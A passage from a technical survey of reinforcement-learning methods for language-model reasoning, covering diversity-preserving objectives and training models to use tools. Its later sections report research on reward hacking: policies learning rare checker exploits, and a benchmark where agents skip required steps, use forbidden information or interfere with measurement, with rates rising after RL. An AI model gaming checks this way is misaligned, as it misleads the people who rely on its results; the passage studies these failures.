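| Low-probability regularization | 8 | 50.6% | 57.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.6% | 57.4% |
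| Entropy bonus, $c$ = 0.002 | 1 | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| Low-probability regularization | 1 | 52.5% | 60.2% |

Raising the upper limit added four to five points when the trainer made eight updates per batch. But for the 14-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO with one update per batch did even better. The entropy bonus did badly on both models, although the researchers report only one value of $c$.

Low-probability regularization had the best average on both models, and a longer run stayed stable for 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours. But the formula doesn't easily explain this success. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.90, "but" with 0.06, "wait" with 0.03 and "cost" with 0.01. The filter removes "cost" and raises "wait" to 0.0303. With one update per batch, the penalty raises the logit of "wait" by about 0.0003 for a step of size 1, while an advantage of −0.58 lowers it by 0.56.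 The penalty is far too weak to cancel one such update, so if the method protects tokens like "wait", it must do so less directly.

These results also measure accuracy, not the number of strategies. A policy that often writes "wait" may just be rechecking the same method.

### Training for pass@k

If a model will get many attempts at each problem, a trainer can maximize pass@k instead of accuracy on one attempt. This multiplies the ordinary gradient for a problem with success rate $p$ by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, the weight that Chen and colleagues used in their account of overtraining. With $k$ = 8, the weight is 5.6 at a success rate of 5%, 0.06 at 50%, and 0.0005 at 75%, the rate in the example group. Training on the example problem therefore nearly stops, and the rare method survives because the policy hardly changes. Single-attempt accuracy may suffer, since training does little to improve a success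 rate of 50%.

The main objection to this objective is that its signal vanishes when it is most needed. Once the policy relies on one dependable method, the weight is close to zero and nothing brings the other methods back. A problem that the policy almost never solves has a weight close to 8, but nearly every group lacks a correct rollout, so the trainer usually can't estimate the gradient.

The weight also depends only on the problem's total success rate, so it scales the updates for both correct methods equally. The common method still gains on the rare one, but more slowly. Bayesian Boundary Gating uses an estimate of the same weight and has the same limitation.

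*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested two versions of pass@k training as baselines for its own method. The tasks were optimization problems presented as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid answers of different quality, so a policy that settles for the first valid one will score poorly. Pass@k training produced valid answers more often than GRPO, but the answers were no better on average. The two pass@k versions gave valid answers to 56.0% and 62.7% of the problems, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. When the score also reflected how good each answer was compared with a standard solver's, the pass@k versions reached only 33.3% and 34.8%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

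### Matching a distribution instead of maximizing reward

Another option is to give the policy a target that includes many good responses. A common choice is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/T}}{Z}$$

where $T$ is a temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good responses have equal probability under this target, and a lower temperature favours higher rewards more strongly. The difficulty is that $Z$ sums over every possible response.

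FlowRL learns an estimate of $Z$ and trains the policy to minimize its reverse KL divergence from the target. Li and colleagues argue that this still encourages the policy to concentrate. In their tests, FlowRL scored 38.9% for answer quality on the optimization problems, close to GRPO's score. On six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 40.2%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. Li and colleagues propose a competing method, so their figures are weak evidence about how well FlowRL works when its own developers tune it.

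Li and colleagues' method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), avoids the sum over all responses by building a target for each group of rollouts:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}, \qquad L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the average log-probability per token of rollout $i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the matching term. With $T = 1$, the target assigns a probability of 0.148 to each of the six correct rollouts in the example and 0.055 to each of the two wrong ones.

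DMPO raised answer quality from GRPO's 38.4% to 43.1% on the image version of the optimization problems, and from 40.1% to 43.9% on the text version. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining the matching term with GRPO.

It is less clear that DMPO preserves strategies. It averages log-probabilities over tokens, which nearly removes the difference between a common strategy and a rare one. If two solutions of 1,000 tokens differ in probability by a factor of five, their averages differ by only 0.0016, which barely affects the matching term. Li and colleagues also claim that a perfect match would make the policy sample responses in proportion to $e^{r/T}$, but this doesn't follow, because matching per-token averages doesn't guarantee that the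 probabilities of whole responses match. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's. Better answers are good evidence for DMPO, but they don't establish that the policy kept more strategies.

*Inverse probability scaling*, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, acts more directly on how often each outcome appears. It divides the reward for an outcome by the share of the group that reached it:

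$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \epsilon)}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ stops very rare outcomes from getting very large rewards. In the earlier example, where A had a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, a plain gradient step raised both logits. With exact inverse scaling, A's logit falls by 0.2 and B's rises by 0.6. Training settles when A and B are equally likely, because the stable distribution is proportional to reward and both have the same reward.

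The method greatly increased coverage on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known set of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained policy found, averaged over five runs:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
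| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The results depend on settings in ways that are hard to predict. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2 on the causal task, coverage was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64.

Inverse scaling also works on final outcomes, so it has no effect on math problems with one right answer. Every correct rollout reaches the same outcome and gets the same multiplier, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. In a grid experiment with two goals, the policy kept reaching both but settled on a few routes to each.

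The KL penalty can also be changed to apply only to correct responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the penalty

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{+})$$

where the plus sign means the distribution after removing every response the checker rejects. If the reference model uses A three times as often as B, the penalty is zero for any policy with the same ratio, whatever its accuracy. The best policy under this objective is the filtered model that Dymetman describes.

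The paper proves that an ordinary KL penalty keeps the best policy below perfect accuracy, but the shortfall can be tiny. With a reference model that is correct 80% of the time and a penalty weight of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a best accuracy of 98.2% for forward KL and 99.999% for the reverse KL that GRPO uses. The stronger reason to use the new penalty is that, even at a large weight, it can preserve the mix of correct methods without also preserving the reference model's mistakes.

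In a small simulated task with several right answers, the new penalty kept more of them than ordinary penalties did at similar accuracy. The language-model experiments tested whether models trained on mathematics kept that skill while learning to chat, but didn't measure how many solution methods they kept. On a scale where 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75.1 with the new penalty, 72.9 with forward KL and 26.4 with reverse KL.

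### Dividing the advantage by the size of a cluster

Uniqueness-Aware RL, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, introduced in January 2026, gives more credit to correct rollouts that use an unusual method. A judge model reads all the rollouts for a problem and groups them by overall approach, ignoring differences in wording and algebra. The advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

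where $f_i$ is the number of rollouts in the same cluster, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha$ = 0, the method is ordinary GRPO.

At $\alpha$ = 1, each of the five common solutions in the example gets 0.58/5, or about 0.12, while the rare one keeps its full 0.58. (This assumes that the wrong rollouts used other methods, since they also count towards cluster size.) Adding up the advantages in a cluster shows what the division does. If the rollouts in a cluster succeed at rate $m_s$ and the whole group at rate $m$, the total is

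$$\frac{m_s - m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

A method's total no longer depends on how often the policy uses it, so two equally reliable methods get the same total. A rare method that usually fails still gets a negative total.

Equal totals don't fully stop concentration. If each wrong rollout forms its own cluster, the penalties outweigh the rewards, and most of the probability that the wrong answers lose goes to the common method. In the simple model with one logit per method, the common method's lead over the rare one grows half as fast as under GRPO. Inverse scaling would reverse the trend if it treated methods as outcomes. In the example, each common solution would get −0.17 and the rare one +2.54, so training would push the policy away from a correct method because it was common.

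Hu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per problem. They report AUC@K, the area under the pass@k curve from one attempt to K attempts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-7B with K = 256, the results were:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
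| Olympiad physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

On the first three tests, GRPO reduced the area to less than the untrained model's, and the new method recovered at least what was lost. But its gains over the untrained model were small, and the two tied on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. OLMo 3 also tied with its untrained version on that exam at K = 128. For Qwen3-8B on the exam at K = 64, the new method scored 0.217, against 0.190 for GRPO and 0.201 for DAPO. The tables give no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise.

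The researchers also counted the solution strategies each model used. They collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those with the same core idea, and checked which ideas appeared in 32 attempts by each model. The trained model covered more ideas than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known approaches, while the untrained model found two. This count measures strategy diversity more directly than pass@k does, but the comparison leaves out a model trained with plain GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the cluster weights.

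The weights might also help because they shrink most positive updates, which could slow concentration on a few strategies even if the judge grouped the rollouts badly. Training with randomly assigned clusters of the same sizes would test this.

### Suggesting strategies and balancing their growth

Uniqueness-Aware RL can reward a rare method only if the policy uses it. Mesh Learning, which Huang and colleagues developed alongside their strategy-collapse theorem, prompts the policy to try different methods. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short suggestions for each problem, naming possible methods but giving no calculations or answers. For each suggestion, the policy considers whether the method applies, then generates a separate set of rollouts. At test time, the policy has to suggest a method itself.

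A second component stops one method from improving much faster than the others. Let $z_i$ be the average log-probability of the correct solutions that use method $i$, and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ the same average under the model before training. The objective subtracts a small multiple of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(U_m\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z - z^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $U_m$ gives equal weight to all $m$ methods. If one of two methods has gained 2 units of log-probability since training began and the other 1, the softmax gives them 0.73 and 0.27. The term then pushes the first down and the second up by equal amounts. If both gain 2 units, the term has no effect, so the methods can improve together. Since it compares growth and not current use, it doesn't force the policy to use every method equally often.

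Mesh Learning had the highest single-attempt accuracy in all eight main comparisons, which tested two Qwen models on four benchmarks. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from 1.6 to 13.4 points. The largest lead was on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-4B, where Mesh Learning scored 56.7% and the best baseline scored 43.3%. Each model made four attempts at each of the 30 problems, so this lead is 16 correct attempts out of 120. With 128 attempts per problem, the lead for the same model was 32.6 points, or about ten problems.

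The suggestions come from a much larger model, so they might have helped by teaching the policy new methods. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving the same suggestions to the other training recipes without the balancing term. Plain GRPO still scored 43.3% on AIME 2026, and most other results changed little or got worse. The suggestions alone therefore don't explain the gain. But the researchers did not report using the balancing term without the suggestions, so the gain may depend on a strong model choosing the methods.

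### When the rare answer is a false positive

If the one rare solution in the example is wrong but the checker accepts it, GRPO gives it an advantage of +0.58, the same as each correct solution and a sixth of the total positive advantage. An exact checker would give it −1.29. Uniqueness-Aware RL at $\alpha$ = 1 still gives it +0.58 but reduces each correct solution to +0.12, so the wrong solution receives half of the total positive advantage. Inverse scaling by method would be worse, because training would make only the wrong solution more likely.

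This could matter even with a fairly accurate checker, because wrong answers often use unusual methods. Suppose 68% of rollouts are correct and use the common method, 2% are correct and use an unusual one, and 30% are wrong and use various unusual methods. If the checker accepts every correct rollout and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 4% of all accepted rollouts are wrong, but 60% of accepted rollouts with an unusual method are wrong.

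GRPO favors common methods, which gives some protection against rare exploits. Egashira and colleagues found that a rare trigger associated with worse answers tends to disappear before the policy learns to use it. A diversity bonus weakens this protection by rewarding exploits while they are rare. The judge is right to put an exploit in its own cluster, because listing the eastbound trains is a different approach from stating a rule. The bonus shrinks as the exploit spreads and its cluster grows, but by then the policy has learned to use it.

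Methods that don't single out rare strategies carry less of this risk. DMPO gives all accepted rollouts with the same reward the same target. The KL penalty on correct responses keeps the share of false positives among accepted answers the same as in the reference model. In Mesh Learning, an exploit gets its own group only if it fits a suggested method, but the balancing term would then treat accepted wrong answers as successes for that method.

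These calculations show how the formulas affect a single update, but not how often real training would fail. The experiments described above treat the checker's verdict as correct, so they don't measure this effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* warns, however, that greater diversity can preserve bad outcomes if the reward favours them. Researchers could test this directly by adding Egashira and colleagues' planted errors to a checker and training with and without a diversity bonus. Trainers could also recheck unusual accepted rollouts before increasing their weight, which in the example would mean rechecking one rollout in eight.

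### What the methods cost

| Method | Single-attempt results | Extra computation | Other model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Large losses at the one setting tested | Very little | No |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Gains of 4 to 5 points with eight updates per batch | None | No |
| Low-probability regularization | Gains of 3 to 4 points over GRPO with one update per batch | Some, to compare token distributions | No |
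| DMPO | Gain of 2 points in mathematics | Little | No |
| Inverse scaling | Coverage reported instead | Very little | No, if outcomes are easy to compare |
| KL penalty on correct responses | Better retention of mathematics during chat training | Extra rollouts from the reference model and the policy | No |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | No loss, according to its developers | A large judge reads every group | Yes, throughout training |
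| Mesh Learning | Gains of 1.6 to 13.4 points over the best baseline | Suggestions written once, plus the balancing term | Yes, before training |

The gains in the table are not comparable across rows because the models, data and baselines differ. Every result except those for the entropy bonus and the clipping limit comes from the people who proposed the method, so independent replication would be especially valuable for the large gains from Mesh Learning and inverse scaling.

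Several groups have tested DAPO, with mixed results. Hu and colleagues found that it beat GRPO on both of their tests with Qwen3-8B. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 6.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 13.3% for GRPO. DAPO also includes dynamic sampling, so neither comparison measures the effect of the clipping limit alone.

Uniqueness-Aware RL probably needs the most computation. Its Qwen3-8B policy could write up to 20,480 tokens per rollout, so a 32-billion-parameter judge might have to read more than 160,000 tokens to group eight rollouts. A trainer could use that computation to generate more rollouts instead. Increasing the group from 8 to 16 rollouts cuts the chance of missing a strategy that appears in 20% of the policy's rollouts from 17% to 3%. It also avoids relying on a judge that could group solutions wrongly. Hu and colleagues gave every method eight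 rollouts and did not count the judge's computation, so their results don't show whether a judge or more rollouts would be the better use of it.

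## Training models to reason with tools

A model that reasons only in text has to carry out every calculation one token at a time. In *tool-integrated reasoning*, the model can call a tool, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, read the output and continue. Tools let the model use strategies that would be far too long to write out, but they also give it new ways to earn rewards without doing the task.

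### One training episode

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. The policy writes a sentence of reasoning and then a line of code:

```python
print(sum(n % 3 != 0 and n % 5 != 0 for n in range(1, 10001)))
```

The training software stops the policy when the code block is complete and runs the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage other systems. The interpreter returns 5333. The software adds this output to the context, and the policy continues with more code or a final answer. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop like this with up to ten rounds of code. It stops the policy after each code block because the policy might otherwise make up the output.

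When the rollout ends, a checker compares the final answer with the reference, and GRPO turns the group's rewards into advantages as usual. The interpreter wrote "5333", so the update should not treat it as the policy's choice. A mask $m_t$ is 1 if the policy wrote token $t$ and 0 if the tool did, and each rollout contributes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t L_t$$

to the objective, where $L_t$ is GRPO's clipped term for that token. If the policy wrote 400 tokens and the interpreter wrote 100, the average covers only the 400. The tool's output still influences training, because the policy's later tokens depend on it. Without the mask, successful rollouts would also train the policy to write tool output itself.

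### Strategies that only fit with a tool

The code solves the counting problem by checking all 10,000 numbers. A person would more likely reason that 3,333 of the numbers are divisible by 3, 2,000 by 5 and 666 by both, which leaves 10,000 − 3,333 − 2,000 + 666 = 5,333. That argument takes fewer than 100 tokens. Checking every number in text, at ten tokens each, would take about 100,000. If the problem also required the digits of $n^2$ to add up to a prime number, the short argument would no longer be enough, but the code would need only one more condition.

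Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, formalize this observation as a theorem. They treat all responses that use the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is *feasible* if the model has some chance of carrying it out within a token budget that covers the prompt, the model's text and the tool's input and output. They argue that for any budget, some problems are large enough that a model with a tool has every strategy feasible for a text-only model, plus others. It keeps the text-only strategies because it can ignore the tool. It gains others because the text needed to write out an enumeration grows with the problem, while the code for a loop stays about the same length.

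The proof assumes that the program and its output stay short. One of Lin and Xu's examples, solving a system of equations with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, meets this condition only if the program can load or calculate the matrix, because writing out its million entries would exceed the budget. The theorem also doesn't account for the program's running time, and it compares strategies rather than solved problems. In the original counting problem, for example, the tool makes enumeration feasible, but a text-only model can find the answer by the short argument.

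Another theorem concerns individual responses that a model gives with at least some minimum probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose a solution must contain the 128-bit output of a random function. A tool can return that output, but a text-only model has to guess it, with a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Some correct responses are therefore practical only with the tool.

Lin and Xu also claim that the model with the tool keeps every response that the text-only model gives with probability $\varepsilon$ or more. But their proof shows only that these responses keep a nonzero probability. If the text-only model gives a response 1.2% of the time and the model with the tool calls it in half of its attempts, that response could drop to 0.6%, which is below the threshold if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Both theorems describe what a suitable policy could do, but neither shows that training will find one.

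### Which problems gained

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 problems, using eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They compared it with a text-only model on two years of AIME and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very difficult competition problems:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, text only | Pass@1, with tool | Pass@256, text only | Pass@256, with tool |
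|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Models trained in text alone often fall behind their base models at large $k$, but here the model with the tool stayed ahead up to 256 attempts. On Omni-MATH-512, it solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are only two or three problems.

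The text-only model in this comparison appears to be Qwen3-8B without further reinforcement learning. The results therefore combine the effects of the tool and of training. Testing that model with an interpreter, and testing a model trained for equally long to reason only in text, would separate the two.

Lin and Xu also asked whether the tool helps only with problems that are mostly calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1, for purely abstract problems, to 5, for direct applications of a standard algorithm. The gains were largest on problems rated 4 or higher, but the model with the tool was still about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

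In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model working on a problem about polygons inscribed in a circle derived an equation, then wrote a program that tested the equation for all 10,000 combinations of two whole numbers. In a more abstract problem about complex numbers, the model guessed an answer from a simple case and used code to examine other cases before attempting a proof. The paper also used a language model to label how a 30-billion-parameter model used code in problems it solved. Exploring cases and searching for patterns were more common than exact arithmetic.

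Some of the gain on abstract problems may come from well-tested guesses. When only the final answer is checked, a correct guess based on a pattern that held in the first twenty cases gets the same reward as a proof, and an interpreter makes such patterns much easier to find.

### Why training over several turns becomes unstable

Training usually runs smoothly if the policy can call the interpreter only once. When Xue and colleagues allowed several calls while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the size of the gradient jumped suddenly at times, and the model's accuracy collapsed.

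They trace the problem to tool output that looks unlike the text the model was originally trained on. After reading it, the policy writes less predictably and samples more tokens to which it gives a very low probability. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, which makes the writing stranger still. In one example, the text was normal in the first turn and nonsense by the fourth. Masking the tool's tokens doesn't prevent this, because the policy itself generates the unlikely tokens that follow.

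Unlikely tokens also produce large updates. For a sampled token $c$, the size of the gradient at the model's output is proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\textstyle\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P$ gives the policy's probabilities for the next token, and $A$ and $\rho$ are the advantage and the probability ratio from GRPO's objective, here for a single token. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the square root is 0.014 for the likely token and 1.40 for the unlikely one, which is 99 times as large.

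The ratio $\rho$ can make this worse because GRPO's clipping doesn't limit how high $\rho$ can rise in a failed rollout. If other updates from the same batch raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, its ratio is 20, so the update is 20 times as large.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the rollout collapses in the fourth turn, training also penalizes sound code from the first two. This pushes the policy toward answering after a single turn, which lets it avoid such failures.

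SimpleTIR looks for *void turns*, in which the policy writes neither a complete code block nor a final answer. These turns are rare in successful rollouts and common in those that collapse. If a rollout contains one, the method removes the whole rollout from the update. Xue and colleagues compared this with simpler remedies:

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 73.1% |
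| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Remove rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

The scores for the unstable runs are their best within 1,000 updates, so the low figures don't just reflect the final collapse. Stopping at a void turn helped much less than removing the whole rollout, which supports the view that updates on these failures caused the instability. A model trained without tools scored 22.1% on AIME 2024, so several turns of tool use brought no benefit until training was stable. But the filter is specific to this kind of task. In other settings, a turn spent only on thinking may be useful, and removing rollouts that contain one would not discourage any harmful behavior.

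Cheng and colleagues instead stabilized training by making only one update from each batch of rollouts, after finding that four led to collapse. With one update, the ratio stays close to 1, so the unclipped ratios that Xue and colleagues describe have little chance to grow. The ratio may not be exactly 1, because the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the 30-billion-parameter model, which sends each token through only some of its component networks, reusing the choices made during generation reduced this mismatch and further improved the results.

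The stability of reinforcement learning also depended on the model it started from. Cheng and colleagues first trained their models to imitate a teacher's tool use. Reinforcement learning collapsed when it began after 1 or 16 passes through the teacher's examples but remained stable after 8. After 1 pass, the model called tools often but badly. After 16, it had begun to copy the teacher's quirks, and the mismatch between the two pieces of software was about five times as large as after 8.

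### How SimpleTIR's reasoning compares with ReTool's

Imitation makes training easier, but it may also limit which methods the policy later uses. ReTool, another method from 2025, begins with imitation, while SimpleTIR starts directly from a base model. Xue and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for three patterns in correct responses from both 32-billion-parameter models:

| Pattern | ReTool | SimpleTIR |
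|---|---|---|
| Checking a result with separate code | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Building on an earlier result in stages | 18.9% | 46.5% |
| Correcting code after an error | 25.8% | 38.0% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that skipping imitation preserves more diverse reasoning. SimpleTIR used each pattern in more of its responses than ReTool did, but the figures don't show how many different strategies either model used for the same problem. More error correction could also mean that SimpleTIR made more errors. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. ReTool was also more accurate on AIME 2024, at 67.0% compared with 59.9%, so its correct responses probably include harder problems. The comparison is consistent with imitation reducing variety but can't establish it.

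### Rewards for calling tools

The simplest reward for tool use depends only on the final answer. Cheng and colleagues chose this design because the right size for a tool-call bonus is hard to find, and a bonus might encourage pointless calls. To make tools useful, they trained on olympiad-level problems that are hard to solve in text alone.

Lin and Xu's policy often wrote most of its solution before calling the interpreter, so they gave correct rollouts a bonus that was larger the earlier they first used code. The training reward collapsed because GRPO's normalization can enlarge a small bonus just as it enlarges a length penalty. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct and first call the tool after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The reward for being correct cancels out, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the bonus. Training then makes the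 last two solutions less likely only because they used code later than average.

Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO) instead calculates the advantage from correctness first, then adjusts it by at most a fixed fraction of its size. If a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the limit is 70%, the timing of code use can only move it to between +0.17 and +0.99. When all rollouts are correct, the advantage is zero, so the adjustment is also zero.

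ASPO moved the first tool call on AIME 2025 problems from about token 4,000 to token 1,000 and raised the average number of calls from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same. Lin and Xu read many responses and found no trivial code written just to earn the bonus. Still, the experiment shows that training a policy to use a tool earlier and more often does not necessarily make it better at solving problems.

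A penalty for each call has the opposite aim but a similar flaw. On a problem that every rollout fails, the rollouts with the fewest calls would get positive advantages. This would discourage tool use on the problems where the policy most needs help. The designs behave as follows when every rollout in a group gets the same verdict:

| Reward design | All rollouts correct | All rollouts wrong |
|---|---|---|
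| Final answer only | No update | No update |
| Bonus for early calls in correct rollouts | Late callers become less likely | No update |
| Penalty for every call | Frequent callers become less likely | Frequent callers become less likely |
| ASPO | No update | No update |

Counting calls also can't identify the needless ones. A call might be the only reason a rollout succeeded, or it might repeat a calculation that the policy had already done correctly. Comparing success with and without the tool on the same problem can help distinguish these cases. Cheng and colleagues used this comparison to choose examples for imitation, keeping problems on which the tool clearly helped the teacher. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) when trained on these problems, and 69.6% when trained on randomly chosen ones. A trainer could use the same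 comparison to penalize calls only on problems where the tool makes no difference.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes narrower penalties used to train a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers lowered the reward for rollouts that exceeded a maximum number of turns and penalized the tokens in badly formatted tool calls. Both penalties target clear failures and don't otherwise restrict how many calls the model makes.

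### Too few calls, too many calls and misplaced trust

Giving a reasoning model a tool doesn't mean that it will use it. Cheng and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with and without a Python tool:

| Model | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool available | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
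| 30B, thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| 30B, instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

Qwen's reasoning models, which it calls thinking models, did worse when given the tool even though they almost never used it, so the change in the prompt must have affected their reasoning in text. The instruct model lost the most accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' table, although they write that thinking models are unusually fragile in this respect.

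Imitating a teacher can instead make a model call tools too often. Early in imitation training, the number of calls rose sharply while accuracy fell. The model had learned how to write a tool call before learning when one was useful, and it repeated checks or got stuck in loops until it ran out of tokens. With more training, the number of calls levelled off and accuracy recovered.

Frequent tool calls can still be efficient, though. Cheng and colleagues compared two teachers with similar accuracy, one that wrote short pieces of code and reused earlier results, and one that wrote long, self-contained programs. The first teacher's student averaged 29.3 calls and 37,200 tokens per problem, while the second's averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens and was less accurate.

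Training with tools can also damage reasoning without them. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on different examples and then tested it on BeyondAIME with no tool:

| Examples used | Accuracy without tool | Responses cut off by the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0% |
| Tool use only | 34.1% | 44% |
| Tool use and text-only reasoning | 49.0% | 19% |

After training only on tool use, the model kept writing programs even when it couldn't run them. It made up their output, reasoned from the invented results and often never reached an answer. Adding text-only examples restored most of the lost accuracy.

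The final 4-billion-parameter model, which also went through reinforcement learning, scored 58.5% without tools, above the original 54.3%. It also improved on three of the other four benchmarks but fell from 82.5% to 79.2% on AIME 2025. The 30-billion-parameter model matched or beat its original scores without tools on all five. Training with tools therefore doesn't have to harm text-only reasoning. But no model went through the same amount of reinforcement learning without tools, so these results don't show that practice with tools improves text-only reasoning.

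A tool can also make a wrong answer look reliable. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the original 30-billion-parameter model had to count patterns, treating rotations and reflections of a pattern as the same. Its reasoning led to 2,420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. The model then wrote a program based on the same wrong assumptions, but with integer division, which dropped the fraction and returned 75. The model gave 75 as its answer, but the correct answer was 88.

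Here the interpreter ran the program correctly, but the program solved the wrong problem. Checking the result with more code, as SimpleTIR and ReTool do in most of their correct responses, would not help if the second program repeated the same assumption. This single case does not show how common the error is. A reward for the final answer trains the policy to question results only indirectly, when rollouts in which it does so succeed more often than rollouts in which it accepts the result.

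### How tools widen the room for reward hacking

A policy that writes only text can exploit a checker only through that text, but an agent with tools can also read and change files, some of which may contain the answer or affect the score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often 13 models take shortcuts on tasks that have an honest solution, such as analysing logs, processing data and making code faster. The shortcuts include skipping required steps, using information they were not meant to have, and interfering with the measurement.

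The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A program searched the logs of each run for shortcuts, and Thaman agreed with it on 47 of 50 runs that it had flagged. The harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts:

| Model | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
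| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more often on the harder tasks, which supports the earlier suggestion that models hack mainly when they get stuck. Shortcuts also became much more common when a task had at least five linked steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

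Small differences in the table mean little. The design implies about 275 observations per model, so a rate below 1% reflects only one to three cases. Some results for single task types are even harder to explain, because the paper lists rates as low as 0.3%, while one shortcut in about 70 observations per type would give about 1.4%. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the benchmark doesn't describe the most capable models now available.

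DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model but differ in all of their later training, so the large gap between them only suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts. Thaman describes the comparison as observational. *Countdown-Code* provides better evidence because it tested the same models before and after training in an environment that allowed cheating. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose from 3% in the original model to 38%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 3% after imitation training to 17% after reinforcement learning. These results show that hacking learned in one environment can spread to another, but they don't show that training in a well-protected environment has the same effect.

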